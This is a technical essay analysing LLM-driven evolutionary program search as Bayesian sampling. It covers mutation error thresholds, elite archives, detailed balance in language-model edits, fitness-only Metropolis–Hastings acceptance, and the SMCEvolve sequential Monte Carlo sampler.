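Selection reweights the parents y, and the mutation kernel spreads each parent over its possible children x. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that this is the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, a model of something unobserved that changes at random between observations. A navigator tracking a ship in fog does a similar calculation. Each sighting makes some positions more likely, and the navigator then moves every position forward to allow for drift. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) proves a continuous-time version of this equivalence.

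Akyıldız notes that in many models that track a changing state from observations, the influence of the past decays exponentially fast. For program search, this means that increments in the inverse temperature β no longer simply add up, because each round of mutation erases part of the tilt from earlier rounds.

The inverse temperature also depends on whether the population is measured before or after selection. If the proposer generates every child without using its parent, the children follow p0 in every round, and the parents selected from them follow p0 tilted by a single Δβ, however long the search runs.

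The fixed point of the update is generally not p*. Suppose the population has reached the tilted distribution for some β. The next round of selection moves it to the tilted distribution for β + Δβ. The population stays at β only if mutation exactly reverses this shift, reducing the log-odds of every pair of programs by Δβ times their difference in fitness. Ordinary mutation kernels are not constrained to do this, and even a kernel that leaves p0 unchanged will usually distort a tilted version of p0. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings step, which rejects some of the children, can correct this.

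### When mutation destroys a good program faster than selection copies it

A model with two types of program shows how far the resting point can be from p*. A good type has prior probability ε, and everything else is ordinary. The good type's fitness advantage is ΔR, so selection multiplies its odds by s = exp(Δβ·ΔR) in each round. Each child is then a copy of its parent with probability 1 − m, or a fresh draw from the prior with probability m. If g is the good type's current share, its next share is

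g_next = (1 − m) · s·g / (1 + (s − 1)g) + mε

While the good type is rare, this is approximately (1 − m)s·g + mε. Its share grows from one round to the next only if (1 − m)s is greater than one, or equivalently

m < 1 − 1/s

Below this threshold, if ε is tiny, the good type's share settles at [(1 − m)s − 1]/(s − 1). Above it, the good type stays rare, and its share settles at about mε/[1 − (1 − m)s]. With s = 2, the threshold is 0.5, and the shares settle at the following values.

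| m | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

At m = 0.6, the good type's share is about 3ε, so it stays proportional to the prior, as it would after a mild tilt. At m = 0.2, the share is 60% in both columns, whereas a tilt with a fixed β would make the good type's odds 100 times lower in the right-hand column than in the left. Below the threshold, the final population therefore hardly depends on how rare the good type was in the prior, so no formula that uses only Δβ and m can give the equivalent β.

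The prior still affects how long this takes. A population of 100 with m = 0.2 gets about 20 fresh draws per round, so if ε is 1 in 10,000, the good type first appears after about 500 rounds on average. It may then disappear by chance before it spreads.

For a language model, m is the probability that an edit replaces whatever made the parent good with something typical. A child that keeps the key idea but changes other lines counts as a copy. ShinkaEvolve uses both small edits and full rewrites, and the rewrites probably have a higher m. The threshold gets stricter as the search progresses, because the remaining improvements are usually smaller. At Δβ = 10, an improvement of 0.3 survives any m below 0.95, but an improvement of 0.01 survives only if m is below about 0.095.

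The threshold is a version of the *error threshold* that the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971 for self-replicating molecules. In Eigen's model, the best sequence persists only if its advantage in copying speed, multiplied by the chance of copying it without error, exceeds one. Long sequences are harder to maintain because each position adds a chance of error. If a molecule has 200 positions and copies each correctly 99% of the time, only 13% of its copies are perfect, so it needs more than a sevenfold advantage. Language models can reproduce long passages of code almost perfectly, so m need not rise with program length in this way.

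Iacovacci splits the change in the average growth factor into a contribution from selection and one from mutation. Selection contributes the variance of the growth factor divided by its average. Mutation contributes the average effect of an edit, weighted towards parents that leave more offspring. With s = 2 and m = 0.2, at the resting share of 60%, selection raises the average growth factor by 0.15 each round and mutation lowers it by the same amount.

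Iacovacci's causal interpretation of the mutation term assumes that mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. A language model that is given the scores and prompted to improve them violates this assumption, but the arithmetic still holds. If its edits help on average, the mutation term is positive and adds to the effect of selection. The redraw model omits this possibility, so it underestimates a proposer that often improves on its parents.

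### Archives that never discard their best program

Most systems avoid the threshold by keeping the best programs permanently. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves ranking algorithms for search engines, each island stores programs in a grid, with cells for different ranges of code length and of difference from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores strictly higher than the current occupant. A bad edit therefore can't destroy a good program, because the original stays in the grid.

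Such an archive is no longer a sample from the prior tilted by fitness at any fixed β, because the good type's share depends on the number of reserved places and hardly at all on the prior. In a population of 100 with s = 2 and m = 0.6, the share would be about 3ε with no reserved places. Reserving one place for a good program raises the share to about 4%, even if ε is one in a billion, because the protected program keeps producing children as mutation destroys them. Reserving a second place raises it to about 7%.

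The grid also treats ties differently from a tilt. Under a tilt, two equally fit programs keep their prior odds, but in RankEvolve's grid, whichever reaches a cell first keeps the other out. If the proposer writes one of them nine times as often as the other, it will arrive first in about 90% of runs. The prior odds can therefore be seen only across many runs, not in a single archive.

An elite archive behaves more like best-of-n, with n increasing as the search proceeds. If every proposal were an independent draw from the prior, the best program after n proposals would follow the best-of-n distribution, whose divergence from the prior is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Proposals based on stored programs can move the search further from the prior than this bound allows, because they are drawn from the mutation kernel instead of the prior.

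When an archive discards nothing, each selection also adds less to the total β as the archive grows, because one new program changes the shares less in a larger archive. Suppose the archive chooses parents by softmax and, to isolate the effect of selection, adds exact copies of them. If selection is weak, growth from n₁ to n₂ programs adds about Δβ·ln(n₂/n₁) to the total β. Going from 100 to 10,000 programs therefore adds only about 4.6Δβ, despite 9,900 selections.

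Stored programs can influence the search without being parents. OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, puts several programs from its grid into the prompt as inspiration, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026). A child may therefore contain a good idea from the archive that its parent lacks.

### The population-genetics counterpart

In one case from population genetics, selection and mutation together do produce a tilted distribution. Yoh Iwasa in 1988, and Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh in 2005, studied populations in which mutations are so rare that nearly all members usually have the same genotype. A new mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* summarises Sella and Hirsh's result that the long-run probability of a genotype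 is the exponential of population size times log fitness (in the biologists' sense), multiplied by a factor that depends on mutation.

The derivation is short for the Moran process, in which one member reproduces and another dies at each step. Suppose a population of N members has type x, and a single mutant of type y appears whose growth factor is r times as large. Its chance of taking over is (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). Dividing this by the chance that a single x takes over a population of y gives r^(N−1). If mutation alone satisfies detailed balance with respect to the mutation prior π, the long-run distribution is therefore

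p(x) ∝ π(x) w(x)^(N−1) = π(x) exp[(N − 1) ln w(x)]

In a program search with w = exp(Δβ·R), this distribution is π tilted by fitness, with β = (N − 1)Δβ. A population of 100 with Δβ = 0.1 would have β = 9.9. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives the multiplier as 2Ne instead of N − 1 for the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the entire population in each generation. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random variation. Larger populations are closer to pure optimisation because chance is less likely to override a small advantage.

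*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* also calls ln Z, which is β times the maximum of the objective J, "free fitness". *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* writes a trait's free fitness as its fitness plus a term for the number of sequences that produce it. Fitness dominates in large populations, and the number of sequences dominates in small ones. In program search, the total prior probability of a group of programs takes the place of the number of sequences.

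*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects to equating population size with inverse temperature, because the probabilities depend only on the product of population size and a separate temperature parameter. This objection is easy to accept for program search, since the formula above already multiplies N − 1 by Δβ. The same paper says the model ignores interactions between mutations, but that restriction doesn't seem essential, because *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* derives the equilibrium for an arbitrary fitness function on whole genotypes.

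Language-model search most clearly violates the assumption of rare mutation, because nearly every child is an edited program and an archive holds many different programs at once. The result also assumes a fixed mutation kernel, but the prompt changes as the archive grows. It assumes a fixed fitness function too, but ShinkaEvolve's offspring factor makes fitness change during the search. Finally, the result describes long-run behavior, whereas Lange and colleagues ran their circle-packing search for only 150 generations.

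Mutation can systematically favour certain edits, and this preference becomes part of π. If the proposer is given the scores and tends to write better programs, π already favours fit programs before selection acts, so it depends on the evaluator.

A search that holds one program at a time and compares each child with its parent avoids the problem of rare mutation. Li's bin-packing experiments work this way, with noise in the comparison replacing the effect of chance in a small population. Detailed balance is then the assumption most in doubt, because a model may often make an edit that it almost never reverses. Even if detailed balance holds, selection tilts π rather than p0.

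## Finding out which prior the mutation step carries

The tilted distribution p* reweights p0, but an evolutionary search soon draws its candidates from the mutation kernel rather than from p0. Repeated mutation without selection converges to a distribution called the mutation prior, π. Unless the search corrects for the difference between the two priors, fitness tilts π instead of p0. A Metropolis–Hastings step would make this correction, but most language-model searches can calculate only one of the three factors in its acceptance ratio.

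### The full acceptance rule and the usual shortcut

Suppose a search holds program x, and the model, shown x, writes y. The Metropolis–Hastings step replaces x with y with probability

a(x, y) = min{1, exp(β[R(y) − R(x)]) · [p0(y)/p0(x)] · [Q(x|y)/Q(y|x)]}

and otherwise keeps x. The exponential favours fitter programs. The *prior ratio*, p0(y)/p0(x), counts against programs that the model would rarely write from scratch. The *proposal ratio*, Q(x|y)/Q(y|x), cancels the mutation step's own preferences. If the model turns x into y ten times as often as it turns y back into x, this ratio is 0.1, so y gains nothing from being the easier edit. Jiang and colleagues prove that the complete rule leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

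The evaluator supplies the fitness factor, but the two ratios need probabilities of whole programs, and a commercial interface typically returns only text. Finding Q(x|y) would require building the prompt that the search would have used if y had been the parent, then computing the probability that the model replies with x. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives token probabilities. These aren't enough if the model reasons before answering or replies with a list of edits, because many different replies can then produce the same program, and the program's probability is the sum over all of them.

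The usual shortcut is to drop both ratios and accept y with probability min{1, exp(β[R(y) − R(x)])}. Jiang and colleagues do this for programs. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) does it for plain-language rules that predict data, and *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) does it for maths problems used to train another model. The shortcut can be useful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the system had to discover that a label depends on whether a sum of digits is even, the accept-or-reject step raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points.

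But a rule can improve results without sampling the intended distribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the ratios breaks exact detailed balance. They say the distribution they reach is close to the intended one, but don't measure the gap. Jiang and colleagues argue that most edits are small, so both ratios should be near one, and that any errors may partly cancel. They cite their high acceptance rates as indirect support.

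That defence is weak. The acceptance rates come from fitness alone, so they contain no information about the missing ratios. The argument from small edits doesn't apply to two of the four kinds of mutation, which rewrite the whole program. Small errors can also compound. If the missing factor is 1.1 for each edit, 50 edits with errors in the same direction give a combined factor of about 117.

Deng and colleagues state that the missing ratios cancel only if the mutation step satisfies detailed balance with respect to the base distribution, which here is p0. Asking the model for reversible edits doesn't ensure this, because an edit and its reverse can both be possible and still have very different probabilities.

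### What a fitness-only rule samples

Suppose instead that the mutation kernel satisfies detailed balance with respect to some other distribution π, so that π(x)Q(y|x) = π(y)Q(x|y) for every pair of programs. The fitness-only rule then samples from

q(x) = π(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z_π

where Z_π makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, take a search whose current program follows q, and calculate the probability that it holds x and moves to a different program y in one step:

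q(x) · Q(y|x) · min{1, exp(β[R(y) − R(x)])} = (1/Z_π) · π(x)Q(y|x) · min{exp(βR(x)), exp(βR(y))}

Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, because π(x)Q(y|x) is symmetric by assumption and the minimum of two numbers doesn't depend on their order. So as much probability flows from x to y as from y to x, and q stays the same. If edits can eventually lead from any program to any other, q is the only distribution that stays the same.

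The factor exp(βR(x)) appears in both q and p* and is never zero, so the two are equal only if π = p0. This holds at every β, and a longer run doesn't remove the difference, because the search converges to q. Under detailed balance, the product of the two missing ratios is [p0(y)/π(y)] / [p0(x)/π(x)], which is the correction needed to replace π with p0.

The effect can be large. In the circle-packing example, suppose the model turns a grid program into an optimiser 30% of the time and into a hybrid 2%. It turns an optimiser into a grid 50% of the time and into a hybrid 20%. It turns a hybrid into a grid 5% of the time and into an optimiser 30%. Otherwise it returns a program of the same type. This kernel satisfies detailed balance with π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for grids, optimisers and hybrids respectively.

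| | p0 | π | p0 tilted at β = 10 | π tilted at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.015 |
| Optimiser | 0.0999 | 0.3 | 0.447 | 0.068 |
| Hybrid | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.916 |

The hybrid's share is about 100 times larger than p* predicts, because a design that the model almost never writes from scratch can still be an easy edit of an existing program. A design's share can also be smaller than p* predicts, if the model tends to edit unusual designs back into familiar ones.

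Someone who saw only the final shares and assumed that the search had tilted p0 would overestimate β. Comparing the optimiser with the grid would give β = 18, and comparing the hybrid with the optimiser would give β = 32. This disagreement is a sign that p0 is the wrong starting distribution.

### Mutations that run in circles

A kernel without detailed balance usually still has a mutation prior, but π and fitness together no longer determine the result. Suppose the model can edit grids only into optimisers, optimisers only into hybrids, and hybrids only into grids. It makes the edit half the time and otherwise returns the parent unchanged. Without selection, each type makes up a third of the total, and the same is true if the edits run in the opposite direction.

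With the fitness-only rule at β = 10, the two kernels give different results. In the original direction, the hybrid ends with 98.7% of the total, and the optimiser and the grid have 0.7% each, although the optimiser is fitter than the grid. In the reverse direction, the hybrid has 70.5%, the optimiser 26.0% and the grid 3.5%. The formula π·exp(βR) incorrectly gives 94.6% for the hybrid, 4.7% for the optimiser and 0.6% for the grid in both cases.

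The difference comes from how the search leaves the hybrid. In the original direction, the model can edit a hybrid only into a grid, and the rule accepts that large loss of fitness only 0.7% of the time. In the reverse direction, the model edits it into an optimiser, which the rule accepts 5% of the time. The distribution π doesn't show which edits lead where, so no formula that uses only π, β and fitness can give the right answer. One has to solve for the resting distribution from the whole kernel, which is impossible for a space as large as all programs.

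### Song and colleagues' evidence for detailed balance

The closed form is therefore useful only if language models satisfy detailed balance at least roughly. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) report evidence that the models tend to, and conjecture that this tendency is universal.

They describe the model's preferences with a *potential* V, which satisfies

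ln[Q(y|x)/Q(x|y)] = V(x) − V(y)

Such a V exists if detailed balance holds, and it equals −ln π(x) plus a constant. States with a lower potential are more probable under π, so an estimate of V also gives an estimate of π. The estimated V minimises the sum of Q(y|x)·exp(−[V(x) − V(y)]/2) over all observed transitions. A move to a lower potential adds little to this sum and a move to a higher one adds a lot, so the fitted potential decreases along most moves. If detailed balance holds, the true potential minimises the sum.

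In their simplest task, each letter is worth its position in the alphabet, and the model is given a word whose letters add up to 100 and must write another. They drew 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. In a follow-up, they started 100 ten-step chains from varied words. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's, usually within two steps.

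The two narrow models show how concentrated a mutation prior can be. For Claude, the estimated potentials imply that π gives ATTITUDE about 98% of the probability. But Claude's data can't be used to test detailed balance. Apart from two words that the model leaves and never returns to, every observed move goes to or from ATTITUDE, so the words form a star with no loops. Any chain of two-way moves on a star satisfies detailed balance automatically, because there is no loop for probability to circulate around.

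GPT-5 Nano's data contain loops. Under detailed balance, the product of the three transition probabilities around a triangle of words must be the same in both directions. Song and colleagues found 140 triangles in which all six transitions occurred, and the two products agreed within sampling error. This is their cleanest test because it compares measured frequencies directly, without fitting a potential. But it leaves out triangles in which the model never made one of the moves, where strong circulation would be most likely to appear.

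Song and colleagues' larger experiment is closer to evolutionary search. It uses an agent called IdeaSearchFitter, in which ten language-model generators propose formulas to fit a dataset. Song and colleagues set the agent to choose parents almost uniformly, which nearly removes selection by score, and recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. The measured log-ratio of forward to backward transitions correlated with the difference in fitted potential (r = 0.92).

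The potential also differs from fitness. Song and colleagues note that the formulas with low potential, which the models favour, don't necessarily fit the data better. They searched for an explicit function that predicts a formula's potential from its structure and found one with 49 parameters. Of 9,769 frequent transitions, about 70% lowered this function's value and 26% raised it.

Two of their examples show this. The formula a·tanh(bx) + c has a potential of −1.57, and a·tanh(bx + d) + c has a potential of 5.70. Taken at face value, these potentials make the longer formula about 1,400 times less probable under π. Yet with well-chosen constants, the longer formula fits any dataset at least as well, because setting d to zero gives the shorter one. A preference for simple formulas may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the evaluator.

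### How far the evidence goes

The correlation of 0.92 covers a small part of the data. Only 2,551 of the 7,484 formulas occurred more than once as a starting point. The comparison uses about 1,317 pairs with transitions in both directions, while another 18,935 pairs have transitions in only one direction. Song and colleagues check the one-way pairs against an inequality that detailed balance implies. Most are consistent with it, but the check is weak because most of these pairs have only one observed transition. The main comparison also leaves out pairs whose fitted potentials differ by more than about 10.8.

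Song and colleagues also exclude cases where the model returns the formula it was shown. This changes which distribution they recover, but not whether detailed balance holds. The fitted potential describes π(x) multiplied by the probability that the model changes x. If the model often returns a formula unchanged, the potential understates that formula's share of π.

Another problem is that they test the potential on the same transitions they fit it to. To measure how much correlation the fitting alone creates, they redrew every transition's destination at random and repeated the analysis. They also simulated the same number of samples from a process that satisfies detailed balance exactly. For comparison, they built agents whose states are random strings of digits, with no meaning for the model to respond to.

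| Task | Two-way pairs | r, random destinations | r, measured | r, simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

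Fitting alone clearly doesn't produce the 0.92. But the correlation varies by task, and for five-letter words it is closer to the value for random strings than to the value for formulas. Two further tasks gave 0.79 and 0.84, from only 15 and 7 pairs. Every measured value is below the one for simulated detailed balance, so the condition holds approximately at best. In the formula task, keeping only the 615 best-sampled pairs lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.82. Detailed balance may be less accurate where the data are good, or these pairs may just cover a narrower range of potentials.

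The random-destination control also removes more than detailed balance, because it makes every formula an equally likely destination. A model might write some formulas often whatever parent it sees, and some of the correlation may come from this. A proposer that ignored its parent would satisfy detailed balance exactly, with π = p0. A stricter control would keep each formula's total number of arrivals and shuffle only which parents they came from.

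The result is even harder to extend to long programs. Words and short formulas recur often enough to count, but when Pelleriti and colleagues replayed successful edits, they typically didn't get the original program again. For programs of several hundred lines, nobody could measure the return probability Q(x|y) by counting.

### What repeated rewriting converges to

Detailed balance gives the fitness-only rule a closed form, but that form is p* only if π also equals p0. Theory predicts this equality for one kind of repeated generation, which Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* to uncover GPT-4's background assumptions. For example, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan, then drew a new age at random between one and the predicted lifespan and asked again.

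If the model is Bayesian, this procedure settles on the model's prior over lifespans. Let h be a lifespan and d an age. The probability of going from h to h′ in one round is

Q(h′|h) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h′|d)

Multiplying by p(h), and using p(h)p(d|h) = p(d)p(h|d), gives

p(h) Q(h′|h) = Σ_d p(d) p(h|d) p(h′|d)

The right-hand side is the same if h and h′ change places. The kernel therefore satisfies detailed balance with respect to the prior itself.

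Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. In the task about how strongly a protein affects a gene, the chains stopped changing after seven or eight rounds, and the distributions they reached looked similar to those from earlier experiments with people. They also used the recovered prior to predict separate judgements by GPT-4, and the results gave it modest support. For proteins that activate a gene, the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior. For proteins that suppress a gene, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the uniform prior, though its predictions correlated more strongly with GPT-4's answers.

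Editing a program doesn't meet the conditions of this argument. In the lifespan procedure, only a randomly drawn age carries information about the model's previous answer into the next round, so most of that information is lost. An editing model is given the whole parent and can copy any of it. The argument also requires the model to update like a Bayesian. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that language models do so only approximately, and that the approximation fails for larger samples.

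Experiments on plain rewriting show a different pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into alternating between two similar versions instead of drifting through the many possible paraphrases, so each text resembled the one from two rounds before. In English, this similarity averaged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means identical. A text that hardly changes would also score highly, but comparisons of all 15 rounds show the alternation directly.

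The pattern continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round and when they alternated among four models. It also appeared when they asked for polishing, clarification, a more formal style, or translation back and forth. If the same holds for program editing, switching models during a search may change π less than one would expect.

Alternating between two versions doesn't by itself violate detailed balance, because probability can flow equally in both directions. Wang and colleagues also found that, as the rounds went on, the models could reconstruct the previous version almost as easily as they could produce the next one, which is consistent with approximate reversibility. A more serious problem is that a paraphrase keeps the original's meaning, so each starting text leads to its own pair of versions and there is no single π. Likewise, if a model in program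 search always preserved a parent's basic algorithm, the starting program would influence the result indefinitely.

The experiment probably exaggerates how narrow these endpoints are. In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. An evolutionary search normally keeps a random sample, which allows more variation, and higher sampling temperatures increased the variation in their tests.

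### Prompts that show past scores

Showing the proposer scores brings some of the evaluator's preferences into π, and prompts that do this are common. All four of Jiang and colleagues' mutation prompts give the parent's performance metrics and ask for a better program, and two of them normally add high-scoring programs for the model to borrow from. Song and colleagues' formula agent also receives earlier good solutions and feedback from the evaluator, so fitness also affects the potential they measured.

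Feng and colleagues work out the consequences for a related problem. Their system predicts outcomes such as hospital readmission from a few yes-or-no questions about a patient, and a language model suggests replacements for one question at a time. If the model is given no data, its suggestions follow its prior. The two ratios that are hard to calculate then cancel, and it is correct to accept suggestions according to how well they fit the data. If the model is given all the data and updates perfectly, its suggestions follow the posterior, so the full acceptance ratio is one and the correct rule accepts every suggestion. Selecting by fit as well would count the same data twice.

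In program search, fitness is counted twice if the scores in the prompt give the mutation step a prior π(x) proportional to p0(x)exp(γR(x)), where γ measures how strongly the proposer already favours fitness. If the kernel satisfies detailed balance, the fitness-only rule then samples in proportion to p0(x)exp((β + γ)R(x)). With β = 10 and γ = 10, the hybrid's share is 25.7% instead of the 0.9% the designer would have expected. Someone who only wants high scores may welcome this, but β no longer describes the strength of selection.

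However, a proposer has to write a program before the evaluator can score it, so its preference depends on a prediction, G(x), of the score. This makes π closer to p0(x)exp(γG(x)), and the search samples from p0(x)exp(βR(x) + γG(x)). If the model wrongly predicts that a certain library makes code faster, programs that use the library keep an advantage of γ times the error in G, in nats, even after the evaluator has scored them. A larger β makes this advantage matter less, but running more rounds at the same β doesn't remove it.

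Feng and colleagues avoid double counting by splitting the data at random in every round. The model is given one part when it makes suggestions, and only the other part counts towards acceptance. A program search could do the same by showing the model scores on some test cases and using others to decide acceptance, provided that the evaluator adds up results from many separate cases. This wouldn't work for a circle packing, which has only one score. The method also requires that the model not be shown the question it is replacing. When the model edits a parent it has been shown, splitting the tests doesn't remove the proposal ratio.

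### Estimating π for a particular search

The most direct way to find π is to run long series of edits with selection switched off, as Li did for bin packing. The prompt has to stay fixed apart from the parent, so that the kernel doesn't change during the measurement. Starting from several very different programs shows whether there is a single π. If series that start from grids still consist of grids after a hundred edits, and series that start from optimisers still consist of optimisers, the result still depends on the starting program.

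The same program rarely recurs exactly, so it is better to count families of programs, such as grids and optimisers. If the kernel satisfies detailed balance for individual programs, the flows between families must balance too. Circulation among families therefore proves that the closed form fails, but balance among families doesn't prove that it holds within them.

Drawing a separate sample from the task description alone gives p0 for the same families. Repeating the edits with all scores removed from the prompt then separates two possible causes of a gap between π and p0. The part of the gap that remains without scores comes from editing itself, and the rest comes from how the model responds to the scores of earlier programs.

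## Running the search as a sequential Monte Carlo sampler

A Metropolis–Hastings step with a high β rejects almost every edit that lowers fitness, so a search that starts at its final β can stay near the first decent program it finds for the whole run. Sequential Monte Carlo instead starts at β = 0, where the target is the prior, and raises β in stages, updating a population of programs to match the new target at each stage. Jiang and colleagues built SMCEvolve on this method. SMCEvolve's components correspond closely to those of a textbook sampler, so one can check each against the theory.

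### The procedure

1. Draw N programs from the prior p0, score them, and set β to 0.
2. Choose the next increase, Δβ, by a rule that keeps the population from depending on too few programs.
3. Pick N parents, with repeats allowed, with probabilities proportional to exp(Δβ·R).
4. Have the model edit each parent K times in a row. After each edit, apply the fitness-only acceptance rule with the new β to decide whether the child replaces the current program.
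5. Return to step 2 until β reaches its target value.

With T stages, this takes N·K·T calls to the language model. Jiang and colleagues used N = 8, K = 2 and a target β of 20. They ran two such populations as islands for up to 15 stages, so a run could make at most 480 calls. Every third stage, each island sent its best program to the other.

As shown earlier, selection with the weights exp(Δβ·R) turns a prior tilted by β into one tilted by β + Δβ, so the resampling in step 3 doesn't require the prior's density.

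Jiang and colleagues list these weights as exact, but they are exact only if the mutation step is. In the general theory, a program that moves from x to y gets the weight

w = p_new(y) L(x|y) / [p_old(x) M(y|x)]

Here M(y|x) is the probability that the whole mutation step turns x into y, and L(x|y) is a distribution over the possible parents of y, which the designer may choose. SMCEvolve's derivation uses L(x|y) = p_new(x)M(y|x)/p_new(y), which reduces the weight to p_new(x)/p_old(x). Because L is a distribution, it must sum to one over all parents x, which requires Σ_x p_new(x)M(y|x) = p_new(y). The mutation step must therefore leave the new target distribution unchanged. With the fitness-only acceptance rule in step 4, it generally doesn't, so the weights are approximate too.

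### Choosing the next β

If Δβ is too large, one or two programs receive nearly all the weight, and the next population consists of their copies. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how close the weights are to this. For weights u₁, …, u_N,

ESS = (u₁ + … + u_N)² / (u₁² + … + u_N²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one program dominates. SMCEvolve chooses the largest Δβ that keeps the ESS at or above κN, with κ = 0.9.

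A population of two grids, one optimiser and one hybrid from the circle-packing example has an ESS threshold of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Dividing every weight by a grid's weight simplifies the arithmetic without changing the ESS, so the weights below are exp(Δβ·(R − 0.5)).

| | Fitness | Δβ = 1 | Δβ = 1.5 | Δβ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grid B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimiser | 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
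| Hybrid | 1.0 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Sum | | 4.87 | 5.47 | 6.21 |
| Sum of squares | | 6.21 | 8.30 | 11.61 |
| ESS | | 3.82 | 3.60 | 3.32 |

An increase of 1 is smaller than necessary, and an increase of 2 is too large. Bisection tries the midpoint, keeps whichever half of the interval contains the threshold, and repeats. Here the first midpoint, 1.5, is almost exactly right.

Dividing the weights at Δβ = 1.5 by their sum gives selection probabilities of 18% for each grid, 25% for the optimiser and 39% for the hybrid. Over four picks, the expected number of copies is 0.73 for each grid, 0.99 for the optimiser and 1.55 for the hybrid. SMCEvolve uses *systematic resampling*, which randomly rounds each expected number up or down, so the hybrid gets one or two copies and is certain to survive this step.

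With κ = 0.9 the stages are small. If fitness in the population is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the ESS is about N·exp(−Δβ²σ²). The rule then sets Δβ to about 0.32/σ, which raises average fitness by about a third of σ per stage. As the population becomes more uniform, σ shrinks and β rises faster. Jiang and colleagues observed this acceleration on circle packing.

The acceleration also exposes a weakness in the stopping rule. If all the programs in a population have the same fitness, their weights are equal and the ESS stays at N for any Δβ. Only a separate cap, which limits each Δβ to a third of the target β, then slows the schedule. Because the rule uses only the scores in the current population, it can't distinguish convergence from stalling at a local optimum, a flaw Jiang and colleagues criticise in earlier systems. A population stuck on one mediocre design produces the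 same ESS as one that has found the best design, and in both cases the run soon ends.

### Four ways to edit a program

For each edit, SMCEvolve uses one of four prompts. Two are for small changes to specific passages, and two are for a complete rewrite. One prompt of each kind shows only the parent, and the other also shows "inspiration" programs, which are the two highest-scoring ones and two whose text differs most from the parent. SMCEvolve picks these from all the programs the model has written, including those the acceptance step rejected.

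The system picks the prompt by *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate and narrows that distribution as results come in. Before each edit, it draws one random value from each distribution and uses the prompt with the highest value. Suppose one prompt has succeeded in six of ten attempts and another in one of two. Starting from a uniform distribution, their estimated success rates are 58% and 50%. If these were the only two prompts, the system would still pick the second about 38% of the time, because its estimate is much less certain. The system almost never picks a prompt with a long record of failure. On circle packing, the prompts with inspiration had much higher acceptance rates, and the system came to use them more often.

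The acceptance step becomes stricter as β rises. An edit that turns a hybrid into an optimiser lowers fitness by 0.3, and the rule accepts it 64% of the time at β = 1.5 but only 0.25% at β = 20. In early stages the sampler therefore often accepts edits that lower fitness, but later it mostly accepts improvements.

Both the inspiration and the choice of prompt make an edit depend on more than its parent. A fixed mixture of four valid kernels is valid, but a mixture that changes with past results can converge to a different distribution. Jiang and colleagues classify the adaptive choice of prompt, the acceptance step and the exchange between islands as approximations.

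### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns averages. Let f be any fixed function of a program with values between −1 and 1, such as its rescaled fitness or an indicator of whether it uses a grid. If the assumptions hold and N, T and K are large enough, then with probability at least 3/4 the average of f over the final population is within ε of its average under p*. The number of model calls this requires is

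N·T·K = Õ( [max(ε⁻², κ⁻¹) / (1 − ρ)] · βΔ_R )

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Δ_R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible fitness, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly mutation explores. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the computation required, while doubling β or Δ_R doubles it. Repeating the run and taking the median estimate can raise the probability above 3/4.

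Jiang and colleagues adapt the result from a general theorem by Marion, Mathews and Schmidler in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators* (2018) and translate it into the terms of program search. Their main new step is a short argument that bounds the ratio p*(x)/p0(x). This ratio equals exp(βR(x))/Z, and Z is at least the exponential of β times the lowest fitness, so the logarithm of the ratio is at most βΔ_R. This bound limits how much the population's distribution has to change to get from p0 to p*.

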